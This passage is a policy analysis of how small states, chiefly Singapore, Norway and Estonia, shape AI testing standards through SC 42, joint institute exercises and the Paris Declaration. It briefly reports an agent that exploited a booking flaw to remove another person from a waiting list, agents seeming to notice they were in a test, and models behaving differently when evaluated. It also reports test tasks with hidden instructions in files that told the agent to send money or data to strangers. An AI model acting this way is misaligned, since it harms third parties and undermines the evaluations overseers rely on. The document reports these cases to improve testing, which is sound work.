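Singapore clearly made a proposal, which answers the first of the five questions for telling influence from adoption, and enough SC 42 members backed it for it to become a project. This is better evidence of influence than Ireland's convenorships, because the project's subject and scope came from Singapore.

The second question, whether the content is in the final text, cannot be answered yet because there is no final text. The project leader's name does not appear in the public records, although the proposing country normally nominates the leader. The project belongs to JWG 2, a joint working group of SC 42 and SC 7, the ISO/IEC committee on software engineering. British experts convene the group, so Singapore does not run its meetings.

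SC 42 would probably have produced something on testing generative AI even without Singapore, because the red-teaming project was already under way and companies were asking for common methods. MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, is also contributing to part 8 and describes it as a document about what makes a good benchmark. Parts 42119-2 and 42119-3 of the series, which are published or nearly published, already cite MLCommons benchmarks. If the final text has a strong section on building benchmarks, MLCommons may deserve as much credit for it as Singapore does. Singapore's separate contribution is more likely to be the timing and the decision to cover the systems people use instead of the underlying models.

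There is no public sign that a large country wanted something else, so the case is little evidence of how Singapore would fare in a dispute. The closest thing to a conflict is the overlap with JWG 5's work, which Singapore resolved in its proposal by deferring to the existing project. That was sensible, and the procedure favours it, but it means Singapore has not yet had to defend a clause.

Nobody can use the specification yet, and when it appears it will have the weaker standing of a Technical Specification. Enterprise Singapore's director-general, Choy Sauw Kook, said at the plenary that a standard's impact is measured by its adoption.

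### Agents and accredited testers

The scope may become outdated, because many companies now use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and an agent that changes a booking or sends an email does more than turn text into text. On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a second guide, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. More than 20 companies that use or test AI contributed to it, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, as did Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

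The new kit tests both an agent's result and how the agent reached it. Ng gave the example of an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the customer got a place could easily have passed the agent.

AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps in the kit: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and the agent's activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers also check which tools and information the agent used and whether it stayed within its permissions. Singapore would probably need another proposal or an agreement to widen part 8 to take any of this to SC 42.

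On the same day, IMDA announced the first five firms that the AI Verify Foundation had accredited as testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The pilot's participants had asked for a scheme like this more than a year earlier.

The AI Verify Foundation checks a firm's finances, track record and capacity, and compares the tests the firm claims to offer with guidance such as the Starter Kit, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Applying is free, and accreditation lasts 12 months. Firms must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation covers only the kinds of testing that the firm has demonstrated, and the foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe.

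The scheme gives testing firms that want to be on the list a reason to follow the Starter Kit, though no law requires them to. It also concentrates several roles, because IMDA wrote the kit and its subsidiary maintains the testing software and approves the testers. The foundation has accredited Resaro, which in January 2026 was one of its premier members, the top tier of membership. Nothing suggests that Resaro received special treatment, but a country with few qualified firms will find it hard to keep these roles separate.

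An accredited firm's report also has limited value if foreign buyers don't recognise it. Singapore's June 2026 road map for standards aims to have assurance "earned in one market" accepted in others (Tan, 2026, *Singapore announces new road map to improve standards and conformance capabilities, partnerships*). This gives Singapore a commercial reason to want an ISO/IEC text close to its own kit. If the final text differs, Singapore will have to revise the kit and retrain its testers, or run an accreditation scheme that other countries don't follow.

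### Could a poorer state copy this?

Singapore had several advantages. One agency worked on the subject from 2022 to 2026, a period in which many governments changed their AI plans. IMDA could also persuade well-known local organisations, such as the airport, to let outsiders test their products. Large foreign companies wanted to be involved. There was also a gap in SC 42's work, since its existing testing documents applied to every type of AI and contained little about chatbots.

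Singapore's timing is the easiest of these advantages for other small states to copy, and its money and companies are the hardest. Singapore wrote an *AI Playbook for Small States* with Rwanda (a country of about 14 million people, so above the usual population limit for a small state). The playbook lists funding, data and skilled people among the common difficulties. A country like Cabo Verde could not easily find 17 organisations with generative AI products to test, or 16 firms to test them.

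A state with less money than Singapore could afford a smaller contribution. IMDA identifies a shortage of benchmarks for particular cultures, sectors and local laws, and the testing tool Moonshot is free. If Cabo Verde wanted to test how chatbots handle questions in Cape Verdean Creole, it might follow the kit's suggested sizes and write 200 prompts on general safety and 50 on each of three narrow topics, such as health advice, for a total of 350.

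Writing and checking the 350 prompts would take about 58 hours at ten minutes each. If the team ran each prompt five times, reading the 1,750 replies at two minutes each would take another 58 hours. The whole job would take just under 15 working days. Even at €500 a day, which a rich state might pay, it would cost about €7,300, roughly the price of sending three people to one plenary.

The result would be a benchmark, and somebody would still have to persuade a drafting group to consider it. A university that joined MLCommons could perhaps bring the results to the group writing part 8 through the consortium's experts. A realistic aim would be a sentence requiring tests in every language a product supports, not a chapter on Creole.

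Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, has specialised in trustworthiness, mainly by investing in people who sit on committees. They include the former convenor of JTC 1's trustworthiness group and two of SC 42's representatives to MLCommons. This puts Luxembourg close to the work on part 8, although it has no toolkit or national testing scheme like Singapore's.

Luxembourg's approach is cheaper to start because it mostly costs salaries. But it depends on a handful of specialists, whereas Singapore's toolkit, member companies and testing firms would remain if an official left. It is also harder to tell what Luxembourg has changed, because holding a post leaves less trace in a text than making a proposal. A poor country with one good language laboratory would probably benefit from Luxembourg's approach only after the laboratory had some results to show.

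## Testing models together with other countries' AI institutes

Singapore helped to lead joint tests that the Network organised and several governments' AI institutes ran in February 2025. It later mentioned them in its proposal to SC 42 on testing generative AI. The Network's work gives a small state a chance to influence how people test AI before any committee votes on a text.

### What the Network does

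The Network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member.

In December 2025 the members adopted the present name, which drops the word "safety", and the UK became coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected the group's "evolving priorities". The UK AI Security Institute's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science of evaluation. The name probably changed more than the work did, because the members had concentrated on test methods from the start and treated the models' scores as secondary.

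Shared testing methods matter because formal standards take years to write. A regulator that has to test a chatbot next month will use whatever method respected institutions already use, and a committee that later drafts a standard will probably start from the same method. Fort (2024) argued in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the institutes are suited to helping develop international standards because they employ technical experts, belong to governments and already work with one another.

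Fort also rated possible forms of cooperation. A small group of like-minded countries scored high for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy, while a body as broad as SC 42 scored the opposite. The ratings are Fort's own judgement, but later events fit the one on speed. The Network published its first guidance in July 2026, before Singapore's project at SC 42 had reached a ballot.

Before that, the members ran three joint exercises.

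| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Subject | Maths, reading, 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity | AI agents in nine languages; cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Several, unnamed |

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on the same school maths problems. They all gave it eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the model answered 96.4% of the problems correctly in the US test, 94.8% in the UK test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test.

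The teams then shared their code and read one another's logs. They had set different limits on the length of the model's output and used different rules for extracting the final answer. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If Singapore had tested the model alone, it could have published a score six points too low with no reason to doubt it.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the scores were 82.7 for the US, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. The scores differed this time because the American team had spent longer improving its instructions to the model, not because anyone had made a mistake. A standard for such tests would therefore have to specify how much effort testers should put into getting the best performance from a model, or at least require them to report that effort.

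The US team also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba, but all the worked examples were in English. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the language part of the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The team took 699 English prompts from existing benchmarks on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set.

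Singapore ran the prompts through two open-weight models, whose developers publish them for download, and a third model judged the replies. People at the institutes then checked its judgments, with each institute covering one to three languages.

Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, though both handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave acceptable replies only about half the time.

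The judge model disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.9% in Farsi. Japanese is not a neglected language, so a shortage of training data probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The disputed replies often opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. In one case, a user asked about DNA testing a lock of a named person's hair, and the reply listed the practical requirements and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, while the reviewers rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

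These errors were large compared with the gaps the exercise was trying to measure, since the other languages all came within about 10 to 15 points of English. If a judge is wrong on 19% of Japanese replies, mostly by being too lenient, a fully automatic test could miss a gap of that size.

Translation caused other problems. Translated prompts that kept English names mixed two languages. Machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct it heavily. Canada's team translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the replies by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer described anything illegal under the applicable law.

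Some replies, especially in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, were nonsense. The reviewers added a "not applicable" label for cases that were neither safe nor unsafe. The results also come from a single run per language and, for most languages, very few reviewers.

The UK led the cybersecurity part, which tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on the prompts and software beforehand, which made the review faster, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

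### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise tested agents. Nine members took part, but the US did not. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers in detail. The agents had 156 tasks in each language and could use simulated tools, such as a file reader. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger.

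One model passed an average of 46% of the tasks across the languages, and the other passed 23%. These pass rates are an imperfect measure of safety because an agent also failed the test if it refused a harmless task or failed to carry it out. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. In at least seven English cases, the agent also appeared to realise that it was in a simulation. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

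Translation was harder than in the previous exercise because the tools were computer code. For example, if a task gives a recipient's name in Korean but the simulated address book still has the English spelling, the agent can't find the person. The team agreed to follow local coding conventions in each language, but mismatches between tasks and tools caused some failures.

Automatic grading was also less reliable than before. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average across the languages. They disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

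The UK led the cybersecurity part, which examined the settings of a test run. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. Running more than five attempts per task did little to reduce uncertainty. Both models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

The full report and UK AISI's summary disagree about the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the full report, Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F hardly changed, but the summary reverses this. The full report's charts and statistical analysis support its version, so the labels are probably swapped in the summary. Anyone who set up a test from the summary alone would take the wrong precaution.

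### What the smaller and non-English-speaking members changed

Singapore, the only small state in the Network, helped lead all three exercises. It ran the language tests on its own software, Moonshot, and wrote the guide that reviewers in every other country followed. No small state has a comparable position in SC 42, where even Ireland's convenors depend on other countries' editors.

Kenya and South Korea are too large to count as small states, but they show what a member can do without leading. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. South Korea tested one model at 11 temperature settings and found no significant effect on its safety. France found a flaw in the judge models' instructions, which asked them to work out whether a task was malicious when the testers already knew. It wrote a simpler version and tried it on a different model.

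Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the role of every member in the three exercises. The countries that led also ran the models. Kenya moved from reviewing replies in the second exercise to designing tasks in the third, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in either, so national income cannot fully explain who ran the models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell from the documents whether a country chose its role, and that some roles may have gone unrecorded.

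The third exercise kept the "not applicable" label and used two judge models instead of one. It also hid the judges' verdicts from the human reviewers after complaints about the previous round. Kenya's tasks have no known successor, as Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025.

If the exercises had a lasting effect, it is most likely to appear in the guidance that the Network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, published in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) recommends checking judge models against human judgements on a sample, running several trials of each question, and keeping full logs with the settings used. These recommendations all correspond to problems that arose in the exercises.

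The guidance refers readers to Singapore's Starter Kit three times, on setting objectives, repeating trials and using judge models, and it recommends Singapore's Moonshot alongside Inspect, the UK's testing software. No SC 42 document on testing names a small state's work in this way. But the references point to further reading, and the structure comes mostly from NIST's own guidance, AI 800-2. The advice on judge models would probably have been included without Singapore.

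The guidance doesn't cover translating tests, although the members had spent two exercises learning how translation goes wrong. The reason may be its scope, which is limited to existing automated tests and leaves out agents and red teaming. A tester working in Slovene still has to find those lessons in the exercise reports.

The smaller members may have more influence on the next document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members meeting in Seoul in 2026 agreed to work on further guidance, particularly on agents. For the same meeting, Singapore's institute wrote a paper on testing whole AI systems instead of models, and France's wrote one on what to test first when money is short. Singapore and South Korea have also tested agents together on 12 realistic workplace tasks. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming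 Challenge 2026* reports that they found an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle data. If the guidance on agents requires testers to examine more than the final result, the two countries could reasonably claim some of the credit.

### Who gets access to frontier models

The first two exercises used models that anyone could download. Frontier models mostly belong to a few American companies, which keep them on their own servers.

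An AI company's customers can send prompts to a model and read its replies, but the safeguards are on. Testers need a version without safeguards to find out what the model could do for a criminal who got around them. They also need access before the public has it if they are to influence the decision to release the model. Only the company can grant either kind of access.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have weaker rights to publish.

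In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. None of the four is a government institute, and a small state's institute has no right to be included in either set of agreements.

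The US government has more say. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). That is four months after the signing, a small fraction of the time ISO/IEC 42001 took. Singapore and Norway have no formal part in the accord.

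Most governments would also struggle to use better access. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical testing.

### What Singapore and Norway have obtained

Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June 2026 to test frontier models and exchange good practice. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that governments were worried at the time about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software flaws by itself. Anthropic, not Microsoft, had built that model.

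Anthropic signed its own memorandum with Singapore four months later, promising technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The agreement also covers responsible adoption and incident response (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*).

"Technical exchanges" could mean anything from a briefing on finished tests to a supervised session with an unreleased model. The company announced the agreement at the opening of its Singapore office, which suggests that the city's value as a regional base helped Singapore get the agreement. Cabo Verde would find it much harder to get the same terms.

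Norway is not in the Network, but it signed a joint statement with the UK in Oslo on 12 November 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UK AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, are to "explore" sharing good practice on security, testing and evaluation, and exchanging knowledge about the abilities and risks of advanced AI. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations.

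The statement does not promise Norway access to any model. Norway would get what the British learn, except what companies have told them in confidence. That could still be useful, because a Norwegian engineer who knows how UK AISI runs its tests would be better prepared for a standards committee. The two governments also plan to look for ways to support each other's work on international standards.

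### Are the companies' own policies the real standards?

There is a fairly strong case that small states are working hard on standards and codes that matter less than the internal policies of a few firms. ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's code of practice both leave companies to write their own risk policies, so each company's framework determines which test result would delay a release. The company also picks most of the outsiders who see the model before release.

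But public texts do constrain how companies test. NAAIMES notes that the EU code requires companies' evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Shared methods help define what that means in practice, so the Network could affect the quality of a company's evidence even if the company alone decides what to do with it.

A second reply is that people mostly encounter AI through products, which anyone can test without a company's permission. Singapore's Starter Kits use this approach. The Network's language exercise also supports it, because the members found weak safeguards and unreliable judge models without special access.

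A country outside the Network could repeat that exercise, since the prompts are public. Suppose Estonia translated all 699 prompts into Estonian at five minutes each, ran them through two models and had someone read the 1,398 replies at two minutes each. That would take about 105 hours, or 14 working days. A health ministry choosing between two chatbots could use the results to decide which to buy.

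Product testing has limits, though. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when they detect they are being evaluated, and that the same model may have different abilities depending on which supplier serves it. A test result can also go out of date when the company updates the model.

Testing local products can help a small state prevent harms that come through organisations it can regulate or buy from. Estonia can test a health chatbot in Tallinn, for example, and refuse to buy it if it gives misleading advice. But these tests would give no warning if a criminal abroad used a frontier model to attack Estonian hospitals, because no Estonian organisation would have deployed the model. The useful tests for such risks happen before release, and Estonia would depend on the company's judgement or on a partner such as the UK.

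## Building coalitions of governments

Estonia cannot make an AI company show it a frontier model before release, but it can join other governments in demanding access. Its prime minister did this on 21 September 2026 by signing the September 2026 Call, in which Norway and Finland asked for mandatory testing before release. Seven weeks later, governments and companies meeting in Paris signed a declaration that mentions the Call but leaves out mandatory testing.

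### What a coalition adds

The most obvious gain is votes. The eight Nordic and Baltic countries make up 28% of the EEA members of JTC 21, the European committee, and have about 7.5% of the population. All of them except Sweden have fewer than ten million people. If all 29 members voted under CEN's formula, the eight could block a draft with any six other countries. They could also block it with just Germany and France, because the ten countries together would have more than 35% of the population.

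Pooling experts is probably worth more. A new SC 42 project needs experts from five P-members, so five small members could meet that minimum alone, though they would still need two-thirds of the votes. They could also divide up the work of following projects. At €500 a day, following one project for 55 days a year costs €27,500, so ten projects would cost one country €275,000. If five countries followed two projects each and shared what they learned, each would pay €55,000. This works only if they want roughly the same things, and Ireland and Singapore, for example, might not.

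A coalition can also bring a draft to the first meeting. In 1982, the Nordic and Dutch telephone agencies wrote a plan of action for GSM before the official group had met.

A large government also finds it more awkward to refuse a group of countries. It can ignore one small country without consequence, but when twenty ask together, reporters list the countries that stayed out. The day after the Call appeared, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as countries that had stayed out.

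How hard a coalition is to ignore depends on the forum. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so a determined group can hold up the result until it wins a concession. Declarations are voluntary, so a government that dislikes one can decline to sign. Two older campaigns, on climate and on shipping, show how much the forum matters.

### Small islands and the 1.5°C goal

The Alliance of Small Island States has negotiated on climate change as a bloc since 1990. Its 39 members, most with populations under ten million, together have less than 1% of the world's population.

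In 1994 Trinidad and Tobago submitted a draft protocol on behalf of the alliance that would have required rich countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. Governments agreed on a protocol at Kyoto in 1997, but its cuts averaged about 5% and ran to 2012. The islands had helped to get a protocol onto the agenda, but the large emitters decided the size and timing of the cuts.

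From 2008 the Alliance of Small Island States asked governments to limit global warming to 1.5°C, when the EU and most large emitters had settled on 2°C. More than 100 countries supported the lower figure at the Copenhagen conference in 2009. The accord that the US, China and a few others negotiated there kept 2°C but scheduled a review by 2015 that would consider 1.5°C. The review gave the islands a fixed date for reopening the question and gave scientists time to study it. Experts reported to the review in 2015 that 2°C was not a safe limit.

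At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together the High Ambition Coalition, which included the EU and the US. The Paris Agreement commits governments to holding warming well below 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C.

The campaign does well on the five questions for telling influence from adoption. The islands proposed the 1.5°C figure, the final text includes it in a softened form, and large countries had wanted something else. Without the islands, governments would probably have kept 2°C as the only goal, since they had already agreed on it. Governments have also used the figure. They asked the UN's climate scientists for a report on 1.5°C, which appeared in 2018, and many countries then set net-zero targets for around 2050.

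In return, the islands gave ground on compensation for climate damage, which they had long wanted. The decision adopted with the agreement rules out using the agreement's article on loss and damage as a basis for "any liability or compensation". The goal hasn't stopped temperatures from rising either, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times.

### The Marshall Islands and shipping

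The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is closer to a standards committee than the climate talks are, because it writes detailed technical rules for ships. The Marshall Islands has about 40,000 people but one of the world's three largest ship registries, run by a company based in Virginia.

In May 2015 de Brum asked the IMO to set a target for shipping's greenhouse gas emissions, but it put the question off. In 2018, with Pacific and European countries pressing for action, the IMO adopted a strategy to cut emissions by at least half from 2008 levels by 2050. The Marshall Islands had wanted shipping to stop emitting by 2035. In 2023 the IMO revised the strategy and set a goal of net zero by or around 2050.

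Because a target does not set requirements for individual shipowners, the Marshall Islands and the Solomon Islands proposed a technical rule in 2021, under which every ship would pay $100 for each tonne of greenhouse gas it emits. In April 2025 the IMO voted 63 to 16 to approve a different scheme, under which ships would pay only for emissions above set limits. A group of Pacific states abstained because they thought the scheme too weak. In October 2025, after the US had threatened governments that supported the scheme, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone adoption for a year.

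The campaign had much more effect on the IMO's long-term goal than on the rule that would have cost shipowners money. The Marshall Islands has more influence in shipping, through its registry, than any small state has in frontier AI, and it still couldn't get its levy adopted.

### The September 2026 Call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began calling other leaders after researchers warned about the pace of AI development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), a news agency story published five days before the Call, described him as in close contact with colleagues abroad. Støre argued that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. The President of the Republic of Finland's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) credits the initiative to Støre and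 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The Call, which is less than a page long, does not define these thresholds.

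The first signatories were leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Ten of the countries are small: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and Singapore. Together they have about 36 million people, fewer than Canada, which also signed. The other nine countries were Germany, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Türkiye, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

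By the next day the Dutch government was publishing the Call with 21 countries. The countries where companies build most frontier models, above all the US and China, were still missing. At home, Støre faced the objection that the Call would change nothing. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quotes Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, as saying that it had no real power.

That criticism of the text is fair, because the text is not binding. But a short appeal was the only thing 20 governments could plausibly have agreed on within a few weeks, and it was ready two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September.

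### From the Call to the Paris Declaration

On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace. The resulting declaration has two names, the Paris Call and the Paris Declaration, and at least two lists of signatories.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and noted that the list was changing. The next day, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, was on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

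Only five of the 20 countries that first signed the Call are among the nine. Singapore, Denmark, Estonia and Germany are not, though the declaration remains open to other signatories. France, Japan and the UK were not signatories to the Call on 22 September. Four of the nine are small states, including Sierra Leone, which has about nine million people and is one of the poorest countries in the world.

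The declaration names the Call alongside earlier efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The signatories took up some of the Call's demands much more fully than others.

| The Call, 21 September | The Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
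| Enough access for evaluators to assess risks | Evaluation consistent with "existing practices and arrangements" |
| Common standards, coordinated by governments | A common framework for evaluation and risk management, supported by common technical standards |
| Shared reporting of serious incidents | Rapid alert systems, and stronger versions of existing reporting arrangements |
| Access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | A role for the Network in making methods and results accessible across regions |
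| Explore an international institution for standards and verification | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information on incidents would help |

The demand for testing was weakened the most. The sentence that replaced it uses the word "appropriate" twice and omits testing before release. It doesn't name anyone to judge what is appropriate, so in practice the companies will decide. A company could meet this commitment without changing its present arrangements with outside evaluators.

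The proposed institution also became much more limited. The Call cautiously suggested a body that would set standards and check compliance, but the Paris signatories agreed only to consider a way of passing on information about incidents. A trace of the larger idea remains in the Dutch text and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which both list "verification" among the areas where the signatories agreed that the world needs quick results. The word is missing from the Canadian version, which is probably an earlier draft, so it seems to have been added later.

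Common standards and wider access survived best, perhaps because they required the least from the signatories. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standardised format and to create a public repository. This could help small states that buy AI products, for example if the format required laboratories to report how many times they tried each prompt.

The declaration's signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. If Norway formally recognised a testing standard, it could remind OpenAI and Anthropic of that promise, but it couldn't enforce the promise without a law, and Google and Meta did not sign. A small government that wants to use the declaration should probably start with this promise, because it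 can decide for itself whether to recognise a standard.

The declaration also goes beyond the Call in places. Developers promise mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Still, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration too weak, and notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

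### How much of this was the Call's doing?

Part of what Norway and Finland proposed is in the Paris text, but it is hard to say whether it would have been there anyway. In its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 had already asked companies to test systems before release and work on technical standards, and France had its own reasons to want a declaration. Governments would probably have promised common standards without the Call. The Call more likely influenced the commitment to make evaluation methods accessible "across different regions", because the wording is similar and rich countries that already have testing institutes had less need of that commitment.

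The Call also faced opposition, which seems to have been strongest in the US. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the US did not sign. The Call's wording was probably cautious because companies were asked to sign too, and they would have had to accept any mandatory testing it demanded. A coalition of governments alone could have kept the demand for mandatory testing, as the 20 had in September, but then no company would have promised anything.

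It is too soon to say whether anyone will use the declaration, but Norway is at least still working on the subject. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. According to the Cabinet Office, Norway's November statement with the UK also mentions looking for ways to reinforce each other's initiatives in multilateral forums. This is a useful gain for Norway, because Britain had not signed the Call in September.

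The Nordic-Baltic group may be better suited to standards work than the Call's coalition. Its eight members already work together closely, and all of them vote in CEN and CENELEC. A shared list of which country follows which JTC 21 draft would probably help them get more wording into European standards than another declaration would.

### The Forum of Small States and its playbook

The Forum of Small States has enough members to win an ordinary vote in the UN General Assembly if they all voted together. They rarely have reason to, because their interests are very different. In SC 42, small states are far from a majority.

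Singapore convenes a digital branch of the group, the Digital Forum of Small States, and used it to collect members' experiences with AI. On 22 September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched the *AI Playbook for Small States*. According to *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the playbook collects good practices from around the world on training people, choosing sectors to invest in, and managing risks with existing laws and practical testing tools. Its examples include precision farming in Mauritius and disease surveillance in Rwanda.

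The playbook fails the five questions almost at once because it gives advice on using AI and governing it at home, and proposes nothing to a standards body. Its value for standards is indirect. Through the exercise, Singapore learned what other small governments lack, and officials in those countries gained a contact in a government that does sit on SC 42. If the digital forum circulated short notes on SC 42 ballots, even an O-member with one official working on AI could send a useful comment on an enquiry draft.

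### ASEAN's guidance

The clearest case of a group adopting a small state's text is in Southeast Asia. In February 2024 the digital ministers of ASEAN, the region's association of states, endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, a voluntary guide for companies. They added a supplement on generative AI in 2025.

The guide has four main parts: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with the people affected. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, has the same four under nearly the same headings. No other member had a comparable document at that point, so the guide would probably have looked quite different without Singapore.

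EU officials visited Asian governments in 2023 to promote binding rules like those in the AI Act, but ASEAN chose voluntary guidance. Most ASEAN governments and many companies were already wary of strict rules, so the choice doesn't prove that Singapore persuaded ASEAN.

It is unclear how much ASEAN members will use the guide. They do not have to follow it, and Vietnam passed its own binding AI law in December 2025. The guide is also less precise than a standard and has no test that an auditor could run. Singapore intends to go further when it chairs ASEAN in 2027 by trying to align the region's approaches to governing AI (Goh, 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*).

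Regional guidance could feed into international standards if the members took it to SC 42 together. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam are all much larger than Singapore, and a proposal from several of them would look less like one country's attempt to export its own toolkit.

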